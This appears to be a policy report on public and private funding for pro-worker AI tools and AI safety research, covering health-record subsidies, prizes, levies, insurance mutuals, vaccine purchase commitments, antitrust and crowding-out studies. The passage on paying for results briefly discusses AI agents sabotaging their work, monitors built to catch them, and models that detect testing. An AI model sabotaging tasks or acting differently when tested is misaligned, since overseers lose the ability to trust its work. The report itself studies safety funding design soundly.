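Governments can also buy tools for their own staff. The US patent office gave its examiners an AI search tool that finds documents similar to ones they have already marked as relevant. It returns results in seconds, while the old system took hours. By June 2024, almost 80 percent of examiners had used at least one of the office's AI search features. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker, provided that examiners use the time saved for harder judgements and the office doesn't employ fewer of them.

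### The lesson of electronic health records

The main precedent is the HITECH Act of 2009, which paid American hospitals and doctors to replace paper files with electronic records. To get the money, they had to use certified software and meet "meaningful use" requirements, such as recording particular facts about each patient. The requirements grew stricter in stages. From 2015, clinicians who did not take part faced cuts to their public insurance payments, according to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*.

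The payments clearly worked in one respect. Some kinds of hospital were not eligible, which gave researchers a comparison group. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* describes a study of 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals. University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports that the share of eligible hospitals with electronic records had been rising by 3.2 percentage points a year, and then rose by 14.2. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The difference between the two changes is

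(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 percentage points a year.

Eligible hospitals may have differed in other ways, but that is strong evidence that the money sped up adoption. Acute care hospitals received $21 billion, or about $5 million per eligible hospital. More than 95 percent of hospitals now have electronic records.

Many doctors hated the result. *The HITECH Era in Retrospect* (Halamka and Tripathi, 2017) praises the speed of adoption but says that the programme "lost the hearts and minds of clinicians". It rewarded hospitals for following procedures more than for helping patients. For example, it required secure e-mail and counted the messages, so many organisations sent them to mailboxes that nobody read. Software companies spent so much effort meeting certification rules that they had little left for making their products easier to use.

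*Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Colicchio, Cimino and Del Fiol, 2019) adds that the tight deadlines favoured large suppliers. By 2017, three companies had 66 percent of the market for acute care hospitals. Several leading hospital groups gave up the systems they had designed themselves, and some closed the departments that had produced many of the field's innovations. Doctors spent up to two hours on electronic paperwork for every hour with patients. Most contracts made it hard for hospitals to tell others about safety problems with the software.

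The government's checks were also poor. Doctors and hospitals declared that they had met the requirements, and auditors estimated that $729 million in payments between 2011 and 2014 broke the rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Report of $729M in Improper Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments*. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* says the programme's checks on how certified software performed after installation "were never effective".

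HITECH shows that public money can quickly put a technology into almost every hospital, even if it makes work worse. Paying hospitals to install "certified pro-worker AI" could easily have the same result, especially since AI products change faster than certification rules. It would be better to pay for results that patients and staff care about, such as fewer errors and less time on paperwork. Medicare could first introduce the payments in randomly selected hospitals and measure the effects. It could also require suppliers to let hospitals move their data to a competitor and report faults publicly.

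A simpler programme, E-Rate, has subsidised internet connections for schools and libraries since the 1990s, and 95 percent of public school classrooms had Wi-Fi by 2021. But it is much easier to check whether a classroom has Wi-Fi than whether an AI tutor helps students learn, as the conflicting results from trials of AI tutors show.

### Prizes and taxes

Acemoglu and colleagues worry that public funding could protect bad ideas from competition. They recommend prizes like DARPA's, which set a goal and let competitors choose how to reach it. They also point to China, which subsidises many rival firms and lets most of them fail, though they doubt that so many publicly funded failures would be politically tolerable in the United States.

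Britain's *Pro-Worker AI Adoption Prize* will recognise three organisations whose use of AI raises productivity, gives workers new abilities or creates jobs. Simon Johnson, one of the three economists behind the pro-worker proposal, chairs the judges, who include the head of the insurer Admiral and the leader of a trade union. The announced rewards are publicity and detailed case studies by business school professors, which universities everywhere can use for free, according to ICAEW's *Prize to recognise worker-focused AI adoption to continue despite government changes* (2026). The Hewlett Foundation will pay for the case studies.

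The prize can spread knowledge cheaply, which helps because the government lists ignorance of what AI can do among the main barriers to adoption. But the prize won't finance a new tool. The British government's Manchester Prize, by contrast, offered £1 million for AI that helps with energy, the environment or infrastructure, and attracted almost 300 entries, according to Challenge Works' *Announcing the 10 finalists of the first Manchester Prize*. A prize of similar size for the tool that most reduces nurses' paperwork in a hospital trial would give developers a clear target.

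The tax proposal applies to the whole economy. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year before tax, and software that can do the same job costs $55,000. With a tax of 25 percent on labour and 5 percent on software, the worker costs the company $62,500 and the software $57,750, so it buys the software even though the worker is cheaper before tax. With a tax of 15 percent on both, the worker costs $57,500 and the software $63,250, so the company keeps the worker. Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) made the same proposal in *Rebalancing AI* and would also treat spending on training workers like spending on equipment.

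Taxing labour and software equally would reduce wasteful automation. However, raising the tax on software to achieve this would increase the price of programs that help a mechanic find faults as well as those that replace the mechanic. Cutting taxes on labour instead would avoid this problem, but the government would have to find the money elsewhere.

### What funders pay for now

The closest match to the proposed research grants is a programme called AI at Work. Schmidt Sciences (2026) awarded more than $3 million to 19 field studies of how AI affects jobs, at up to $200,000 each. More than 300 people applied, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson helped choose the winners. One study will test an AI assistant for factory workers, and another will examine whether AI can help pharmacists give better care where doctors are scarce. At that maximum, 1 percent of the roughly $3 billion a year that the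 US government spends on AI research would fund 150 such studies.

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing quantitative social science research* says that the programme also pays for tests of how to design tools and training, but its priorities for 2026 are the displacement of workers and AI's effect on scientific productivity. Another of its grants is for a study of delivery workers with hearing impairments. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a Chinese delivery app that added a chatbot to handle these workers' phone calls with customers. The workers had been getting worse reviews than their colleagues, but outperformed them with the chatbot. The platform's own developers built it, so some pro-worker tools do get made without a grant, but a published study can still show other companies that the idea works.

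Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, has much more money but spreads it across many causes. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announces $500 million over five years for democracy, education, culture, security and work. For work, the coalition wants AI to enhance what people do and not replace them. If it divided the money evenly among the five areas, work would get about $20 million a year. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports that the coalition's first joint grants gave $8 million to 12 organisations. These organisations mostly do policy research, advocacy, journalism or public education, and none of the grants is for building a workplace tool.

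The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and others plan to spend $1 billion over 15 years on efforts that include AI tools for public defenders, parole officers and social workers, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence*. These workers' employers have little money and often serve poor people, so companies have less reason to design products for them.

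Larger sums go to helping people cope with AI or learn to use it. Siddarth and Zaremba's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* announces an initial $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation for measuring AI's economic effects, supporting displaced workers and finding new ways to share income. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) reports on Raise Us, which will help American states and employers prepare workers. The National Science Foundation is offering up to $224 million for as many as 56 state and territorial centres that will promote AI skills and access, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. The Economic Development Administration's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces $25 Million Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a smaller training programme. These programmes may be useful, but they mostly don't try to change the AI tools themselves.

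### Can anyone tell which tools will help?

The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks governments should not try to steer AI at all. In his Noahpinion post *Why trying to "shape" AI innovation to protect workers*, he asks readers to imagine living in 1870 and knowing that electricity, cars and telephones were coming. Nobody could have said which of these would help workers overall. Cars took work away from people who looked after horses but created factory jobs. Even in 1970, economists would have struggled to isolate the effect of a single invention. Smith concludes that a panel of experts would be rewarding and punishing technologies "essentially at random". AEI gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved their tellers into customer service.

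This is a strong argument against paying officials to choose which inventions to encourage. It doesn't apply to equal taxes, which require no predictions about particular technologies. It is also a weak argument against research on how people and AI work together, because experiments are meant to find out what nobody knows. Prizes for measured results require some foresight, since a tool that helps nurses this year could eliminate their jobs in ten years.

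Smith rightly says that experiments on productivity don't show whether employers will later hire more people or fewer. Suppose a tool lets each nurse see 25 percent more patients. If the number of visits stays the same, hospitals need 20 percent fewer nurses. If visits rise by 40 percent because care is cheaper and waiting times are shorter, hospitals need

1.40 / 1.25 = 1.12

times as many nurses, or 12 percent more. In most industries, officials could only guess which will happen. In health care, the government partly decides, because it chooses how much care to pay for.

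Officials need the most foresight when they specify a product to buy, as they did under HITECH, and much less when they pay for results and review the terms every few years. Medicare also can't stay neutral once AI can handle a consultation alone, because its decision whether to pay for that consultation will influence what developers build.

Smith would prefer stronger unions, cash benefits for nearly everyone, and a tax on profits that rises automatically if workers' share of national income falls too far. These policies would work whichever technology turns out to do the harm. AEI favours training, competition and safety nets, though Siddarth and Zaremba note that the evidence on traditional retraining is mixed. Korinek and Stiglitz concluded that redistribution becomes more important as machines reduce the value of labour. But redistribution can't improve a badly designed tool, and cash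 benefits would not have spared the doctors who had to spend their evenings completing electronic records. Smith's case for unions also overlaps with Acemoglu and colleagues' call to give workers a say in how employers use AI. Dockworkers in Rotterdam came to accept automation after their unions won assurances that they would still have work, which didn't require anyone to predict the future of shipping.

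## Could AI companies be made to pay for safety research, or be paid for results?

A government could shift some of the cost of safety research from taxpayers to AI companies by requiring them to spend a set share of their budgets on it, charging them a levy, or making them insure against disasters. It could also promise to buy safety technology once somebody gets it to work. A levy would be the hardest to dodge, because a company that only had to fund its own safety research could relabel other work as safety research. Insurance could do more to make companies careful, though only under strict conditions. Payment for results suits only safety problems whose solutions somebody knows how to test.

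| Method | Who chooses the research | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Required share of research spending | Each company | Companies can call ordinary work "safety" |
| Levy paid into an independent fund | The fund | It costs careful and careless companies the same |
| Voluntary industry fund | The companies together | Each company can let the others pay |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer ignores losses it doesn't cover |
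| Prize or promise to buy | Whoever tries to win | Someone has to define success in advance |

### A required share of research

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A legislature could make this a legal requirement.

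The rule would raise a lot of money. Trout cites an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $5 billion on research and development in 2024. A third of that is about $1.7 billion, more than three times what foundations and other donors committed to AI safety in 2025.

Voluntary promises have been less reliable. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible the following year.

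A required share also raises the question of who bears the cost. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starts with a company that uses 50 percent of its chips to make models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Safety is then 5/55 of research computing, or about 9 percent. The company could reach a third in either of two ways:

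| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Capability research pays | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% |
| Customers pay | 50% | 25% | 25% |

In Gan's model, if the resources for safety research are taken from capability research, progress at any given point is about 14 percent slower. That gives safety researchers more time but delays better models. If the resources are taken from customer service capacity instead, new models arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime.

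Gan finds that the better source of computing for safety research depends on what happens to the research chips after the most dangerous period of development. If customers can use them at once, finishing that period early is valuable, and the computing should come from customers. If they can't, some should come from capability research too. One leading company's accounts for 2026 attribute at least 73 percent of its computing spending to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, capability research is the better source in the model in either case.

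The gains could be large. In one version, customers give up services worth about two months of normal use, and the company does much of the extra safety research early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger was lower to begin with. As in Gan's model of competing companies, these figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. They also assume that the company actually does the research.

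### How to relabel a budget

Suppose a company spends $9 billion a year on research, of which $300 million is safety research by anyone's definition. A new law requires $3 billion. The company looks through its existing projects and finds these:

| Existing work | Yearly cost | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Training chatbots to follow instructions | $1.5 billion | Alignment |
| Testing products before release | $700 million | Safety evaluation |
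| Protecting models from theft | $500 million | Security research |

Adding the original $300 million brings the total to exactly $3 billion, although the company has done no new research. None of the labels is strictly false, because safety is hard to separate from product quality, as Trout points out. Including "ethical use" would make the category even wider.

Companies have relabelled other spending as research before. In China, firms got a lower tax rate if their research spending passed a set share of sales. The economist Zhao Chen and three colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the resulting increase in reported research spending was relabelled.

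An auditor could easily check how many chips a project used from records of computing jobs, and cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or serving customers. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, as Gan notes, because good safety research can also make models more capable. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to read the project plans and talk to the staff.

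Checking every project would be unnecessary. If a tenth of a company's safety projects were mislabelled and the auditor picked 50 at random, the chance of missing all the mislabelled ones would be

0.9<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.5 percent.

It would be hard to decide which work had been mislabelled as safety research. One useful test would be whether the company shared the result with its competitors. If a company had to share a method before counting its cost toward its safety spending, it would hesitate to include its best way of making chatbots popular. Some real safety work would fail this test, such as research on protecting models from theft, so the auditor would need a short list of exceptions.

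The auditors would need access like METR's at Anthropic and a legal right to publish, which no company now grants in full. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for audits, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Minimum safety standards for finished products would avoid the accounting problem, and in Tsoy's model they never reduced total safety. However, they wouldn't fund research that competitors could share.

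### A levy

Under a levy, AI companies pay and an independent fund chooses the projects, so the government doesn't have to judge what a company's researchers are doing. Jones ends his paper on AI's existential risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs should pay for safety research.

The world's AI computing capacity, equivalent to 17.1 million H100 chips, would cost about $510 billion at $30,000 per chip. Even a 1 percent levy would raise about $5 billion, roughly ten times what donors committed in 2025. The true figure would be lower because newer chips provide more computing per dollar and companies buy chips over several years.

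Australian farmers offer a precedent, as they pay levies on their output to fund research corporations, and the government matches much of the money. Each farm is too small to pay for developing a new wheat variety that its neighbours could also plant. AI companies are far bigger, but they have a similar incentive to wait for one another to fund safety research.

A levy does little to make a company more careful, because the company pays the same however it behaves. Trout makes this complaint about the US oil spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. That fund also covers damage, which can reduce what companies pay for being careless. A research levy would leave companies responsible for their accidents, so the objection to it is weaker.

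The fund would still need access to the companies' models, which money can't guarantee. A law that created the levy could also require companies to provide that access. The levy would need to apply in several countries, or companies might move their data centres to avoid it.

### The industry's own fund

AI companies already have a joint fund for safety research, but it is small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, started its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with a little over $10 million. Some of that money came from charities and from Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy donor. OpenAI later gave the UK's Alignment Project about three-quarters as much as the whole fund.

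The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, first ran the AI Safety Fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the money directly since then. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than 100 proposals for the second round of grants. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles.

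The fund has paid for useful work. One grant supported a test of whether AI models could help someone carry out dangerous experiments with viruses, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Developers all need this kind of test and gain little by keeping it secret.

*The case for independent AI safety funding*, written for a rival fund, criticizes the industry's fund for concentrating on finding dangerous abilities and weaknesses in current models, and says companies neglect alignment theory and experiments on small models. A rival has an obvious reason to argue this, but one would expect this pattern from sponsors with products to test. The fund's small size is a bigger problem, and it results from free-riding, as in the earlier example of four companies waiting for one another to pay for a test.

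### Why an insurer would pay for research

A mutual is an insurance company owned by its customers. If all the leading AI developers had to insure through one mutual, that mutual would pay for accidents at any of them, so it would save money whenever a safety method reduced accidents across the industry.

Suppose four developers each have $2 billion of cover and a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that uses all of it. The mutual expects to pay

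4 × 1% × $2 billion = $80 million a year.

If a research project costing $5 million a year made accidents a tenth less likely, it would save the mutual $8 million, so the mutual would pay for it. No developer would pay for it alone, because each one's share of the saving is only $2 million. The mutual returns any surplus to its members, so they all come out ahead.

Insurers have done this kind of work before. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the government's road safety agency did, and later lobbied for compulsory airbags. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the cover that nuclear plants must carry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and charges safer ones less. A monopoly gives an insurer more reason to pay for research, because it has no competitors that could use the results to win its customers.

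Trout proposes requiring insurance only from the few most advanced developers, and only for named catastrophes such as a biological attack or a power grid failure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The government would encourage the companies to form a mutual insurer and, if they refused, would force ordinary insurers to provide the cover together at a higher price. The nuclear industry created its own mutual only after the Three Mile Island accident, so waiting for AI companies to volunteer could be a mistake.

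Premiums would be high. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the cover each year, which is $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide much more than $500 million of cover, so a mutual would be necessary.

### When insurance fails

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, is frank about how badly such a rule could go. The mutual would have little reason to fund research in any of these cases:

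- **Companies insure themselves.** Many large companies own a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Google or Microsoft could meet the rule this way without sharing a risk with anyone.
- **The policy leaves out catastrophes.** Insurers will exclude them if the law allows it.
- **The cover is too small.** With $100 million of cover per company, the research in the example would save $400,000 a year, far less than it costs.
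- **The law punishes only unusual carelessness.** Under a negligence rule, courts usually compare a company with the rest of its industry. A better safety method raises that standard, and members that haven't adopted it may have to pay for accidents that used to cost them nothing. A mutual might then prefer not to discover the method. Making companies pay for harm regardless of fault removes this problem.
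- **Nobody has thought of the danger.** Insurers can price a risk that they know about but understand poorly, such as a nuclear accident. They did not foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, and many stopped covering terrorism afterwards.

Critics of using insurance to regulate companies also point to cybersecurity, where some insurers have reduced claims by hiring lawyers who keep damaging evidence out of court, which protects the company without making anyone safer.

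Even a well-designed mutual would spend too little on preventing the worst accidents. If each accident in the example did $100 billion of damage, making accidents a tenth less likely would be worth $400 million a year to society, but still only $8 million to the mutual, because its cover is limited. A higher limit could justify more spending on research. Trout argues that beyond some level of cover, raising the limit would hardly change how careful anyone is, but that may be true only of a company's daily habits. Insurers also don't have to budget for a disaster that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

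A mutual also has no reason to fund completely new ways of building AI that wouldn't make its members' current products safer. Insurance could therefore pay for better tests, monitoring and emergency plans, while governments and foundations would still have to fund the more speculative research.

### What the vaccine commitment bought

When funders pay for results, the researcher takes the risk of failure. A prize pays the winner once. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that is not yet ready, at a good price, if it meets a set standard.

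The best-known commitment was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that kills young children through pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers had little reason to build factories to supply poor countries, which couldn't pay much, and they feared that buyers would force the price down once they had built them. In 2009 Britain, Italy, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion to solve both problems.

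A manufacturer had to promise to supply a number of doses each year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return it got a share of the $1.5 billion, paid as an extra $3.50 on its early doses. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, which earned them 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. At the maximum price, each would receive

300 million × $3.50 + $225 million = $1.275 billion,

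or $4.25 per dose. The vaccine had to protect against enough of the strains found in poor countries and satisfy the World Health Organization. Countries also had to ask for it and pay a small part of the cost, so a vaccine that passed the tests but that nobody wanted would have earned nothing.

The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the programme had immunised more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of those children would no doubt have got the vaccine later without the programme. Rich countries had used a pneumococcal vaccine since 2000, so the companies already knew how to make one. The commitment is therefore good evidence that a guaranteed market can get companies to build factories, but weaker evidence that it can bring about a scientific breakthrough, which some AI safety problems may require.

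### Can anyone define "safe" well enough to pay for it?

Paying companies for results probably wouldn't work for AI as a whole, because nobody has a good way to measure the safety of a system that might behave well for years and then cause a disaster. A vaccine trial, by comparison, can count how many people fall ill. By the earlier 3/*n* rule for rare harms, testers would need about three million runs without a failure to show that the failure rate was below one in a million. Even that would prove little if the model could detect that it was being tested.

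Narrower goals are more promising. A fund could promise to buy a monitor that catches AI agents sabotaging their work. Testers would plant sabotage in some tasks and require the monitor to catch 95 percent of it while wrongly flagging no more than 1 percent of honest work. If a company ran a million tasks and 100 of them involved sabotage, a monitor that just met this standard would catch 95 of those and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Staff who had to read them all might soon stop looking. The buyer would have to set the limit on false alarms much lower, and could find the right level only by trying monitors in real workplaces.

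Developers will build for the test once money depends on it, so the fund should keep its questions secret and change them often. It could also copy the vaccine programme's second condition and pay only when AI companies choose to use the product. For example, it could pay an inventor $20 million for each of the first five companies to adopt an approved monitor, provided that every other company could then license it cheaply. If nobody built a good monitor, the fund would pay only for testing.

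ARIA's programme aims to produce software that comes with a mathematical proof. Such software may be the easiest thing to pay for by results, because a computer can check the proof. People would still have to agree on what the proof should show.

For harder problems, judges can reward partial progress. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to make an AI system report what it actually knows. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, mostly in prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, although nobody solved the problem. This was a cheap way to collect ideas, but prizes of that size could not fund a laboratory. Larger prizes, like those for tools that help workers, would favour competitors that can afford to wait for their money.

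### Competition law

Companies that pay for research together, or slow down together, may break competition law. American courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell as illegal, whatever its benefits. An analysis in Lawfare warns that a court could see a coordinated pause in AI development this way. But courts weigh the benefits of joint research against its harm to competition, and companies that register a joint research project with the government face smaller damages if they lose a case.

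A shared safety laboratory is probably legal, but an agreement between developers to delay releases may not be. Much useful work falls between these two cases. For instance, if a mutual insurer refused to cover any developer that released a model before a certain date, that might look a lot like an agreement to limit sales unless a law had authorised it.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, arguing that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to the companies agreeing to slow down, but not to each company slowing down by itself.

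Amodei had expected the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The request was not popular. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to go slowly would also protect today's leaders from newcomers. Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add an exemption to a defence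 bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether existing law lets competitors cooperate on safety or whether regulators need to give clearer guidance. For joint research, guidance seems better than an antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Companies may still avoid lawful projects because they aren't sure the law allows them. The International Center for Law & Economics gives the example of a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already public. Fear of antitrust law may be one reason they left out unreleased models, where an early warning would be most useful.

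Competitors currently have little government guidance on how they may cooperate. The general guidelines dated from 2000, and the Biden administration withdrew them at the end of its term. In February 2026, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission asked for views on new ones. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) responds to that request. The agencies were still working on the new guidelines in July. They could state plainly in them that competitors may pay for safety research together, test each other's unreleased models and share reports of accidents, as long as they don't discuss prices, customers or release dates.

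Guidance from regulators wouldn't make it legal for companies to agree to slow down, because private plaintiffs could still sue. That would take an act of Congress. But a levy, a spending rule or compulsory insurance would come from the government, so the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything among themselves. They can lobby together for such a law, and even the subscribers suing them say they don't object to that.

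## Does public funding add research or replace what companies would have done?

The best studies, mostly from energy, medicine and defence, find that public research money usually adds to the research companies do. It adds least when it goes to companies that could have found the money elsewhere. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for AI safety grants, although funders already hold much of the data needed to make one.

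### When a subsidy buys nothing

The additionality of a subsidy is the research that would not have happened without it. Suppose a project costs a company 10 and would earn it 12. The company would do the project without a grant, so a grant would only add to its profit. Crowding out occurs when public spending displaces private research. If the government paid a university 10 to do the same project and the company then cancelled its own, the public would have spent 10 without increasing total research. The public might still benefit, because the university would probably publish the results.

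A funder can rarely see which of its grants were unnecessary. If it pays $1 million each for ten projects and four of them would have gone ahead anyway, each additional project really costs

$10 million / 6 ≈ $1.67 million.

Funded projects may look equally successful whether or not they needed public money. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, in which the economist Sabrina Howell summarises several studies, warns that a programme that backs only the "best projects" may waste its money, because private investors would probably have backed them too. Funders are strongly tempted to choose such projects because they make the funder look good.

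### Companies just above and below the line

The US Department of Energy gives small companies grants to test new technology. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, and a separate office decides how many will get money, so a company ranked second may win in one competition and lose in another. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014) uses these rankings to compare companies just above the funding cutoff with those just below it, which should be very similar.

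A first grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52 to 63 percent. One more company with venture capital therefore cost the government about

$150,000 / 0.09 ≈ $1.7 million.

The published version, *Financing Innovation* (2017), also reports that the grant roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital. Companies probably used the money to show investors that their technology worked. Oscilla Power, which makes generators driven by ocean waves, won a grant in May 2011 to test a prototype and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Investors don't seem to have treated the grant itself as a seal of approval, which would have made little sense because the officials' rankings did not predict success.

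NBER reports that later grants of $1 million had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents, weighted by citations. Many companies that had already found investors did not apply. Grants also seem to have displaced private investment at larger companies that won them repeatedly.

The design of a competition also affects its results. The US Air Force used to ask small companies for specific things, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also let them propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Winning an open competition made it more likely that the military would adopt a company's technology and that investors would back the company, while winning a specific one had no measurable effect on either. This is a reason for programmes like AI Forge, which starts from a list of research challenges, to leave some money for ideas that aren't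 on the list.

Howell's results support public funding because the grants helped young companies that could not persuade investors. Howell found little sign of knowledge spreading to others, the benefit economists usually cite to justify public funding of basic research. A safety nonprofit has no product to show investors, so it has to justify a grant by showing who else would use its work.

### Medical grants and company patents

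Evidence on spillovers comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research. Committees score applications, and each institute funds the highest-scoring ones until its money runs out. Which fields have applications just above the cutoff is a matter of luck. For example, if 20 applications in one field fall close to the cutoff, about ten should get money. If 13 do, the field has received three extra grants by luck.

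Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used these windfalls to measure how public funding affected company patenting. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. Half of the patents resulting from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so counting only patents for the intended disease would have missed them.

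This study tests for crowding out directly by counting all company patents in the related areas, including those that did not build on the public research. The total rose, which would not have happened if companies had merely dropped their own projects when public money arrived. The same test in AI would need another measure of what companies do, because AI safety researchers patent little, whereas drug companies patent nearly everything valuable.

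### When governments pay companies directly

Public research budgets often rise in promising fields, where companies would have spent more anyway, so the effect of public funding is hard to isolate. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) avoids this problem by using defence budgets, which change because of wars and elections. When military research spending rises, aerospace companies get much more of it than textile companies do. The paper compares industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009 and separately follows French companies from 1980 to 2015.

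A 10 percent increase in public money for companies' research raised companies' own research spending by about 5 percent. Other military spending, such as wages and ordinary purchases, did not predict research spending, which makes it less likely that companies were spending more to prepare for a surge in military orders.

The percentages are easier to trust than the dollar amounts, which depend on how much companies spend relative to the government. At the average levels of spending in the data, the 5 percent works out to $6 of private research for each public dollar. In American aerospace, where the government already paid for a large share of research, it works out to about 64 cents. If companies spent 100 times as much as the government on a kind of AI research, the same calculation would give about $50 for each public dollar, which is not credible.

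Each public euro given to French companies led to an estimated €0.85 of extra private research. Uncertainty in the underlying estimate implies a range of roughly −€0.1 to €1.8, so public money is unlikely to displace much private research, but it may not increase it either. Moretti and colleagues also found no clear effect on companies' research when the subsidies went to universities and government laboratories. Most AI safety grants go to universities and nonprofits, so their funders shouldn't count on companies to do more research in response.

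### What happens when private money takes over

In 2004 DARPA cut its budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly because companies were paying for more university research. *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, by Babina, He and colleagues, uses this case to introduce a study of researchers at 22 American universities whose narrow fields suddenly lost at least 40 percent of their federal funding. The study compares them with researchers whose fields had no such cut.

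In fields with any private funding, researchers' private funding rose by 29 percent, but their total funding still fell by 14 percent. They published about 15 percent fewer papers, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and more often cited. Their chance of starting a high-tech company fell by about 80 percent of the average rate. They became roughly twice as likely to be named on a patent, but the extra patents tended to be of lower quality.

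Companies' contracts probably explain much of this. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish their results or start a company, while a corporate sponsor often claims the rights. Among the patents owned by companies, more than 40 percent belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6 percent expected from random matching.

The papers came from a medical database, so the 15 percent may not apply to computer science. But the finding about ownership is a good reason not to judge AI funding by its total alone, because the public might have less research to read even if companies replaced every dollar that a government withdrew from university AI research.

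### Higher pay or more research?

Most research money pays salaries, and a country can't train thousands of new scientists in a year. Goolsbee (1998) found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers. The usual estimates of what research policy achieves ignore this effect, so they may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Companies without subsidies also have to pay more for the same people, so they may do less research.

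Postrel notes in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same pay rises. This suggests that defence spending caused the rises, rather than a general boom in engineering.

Suppose a field spends $100 million a year on 500 researchers at $200,000 each. Funders double the budget, and competition for staff raises pay to $260,000. The field can now afford

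$200 million / $260,000 ≈ 769 researchers,

which is 54 percent more, not twice as many. Some of those people may have left equally useful jobs, in which case society gains even less.

Higher pay can attract people from less useful work, and in the long run it encourages students to enter the field, so it is not always a waste. Moretti and colleagues found that public money was associated with a larger rise in the number of research workers than in their pay, perhaps because researchers moved from other industries and countries. This is a correlation, and their attempts to isolate cause and effect were mostly too imprecise to help. Howell and Brown's *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?* found that small companies that won grants paid their existing staff more but also hired more people.

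### Are safety researchers scarce?

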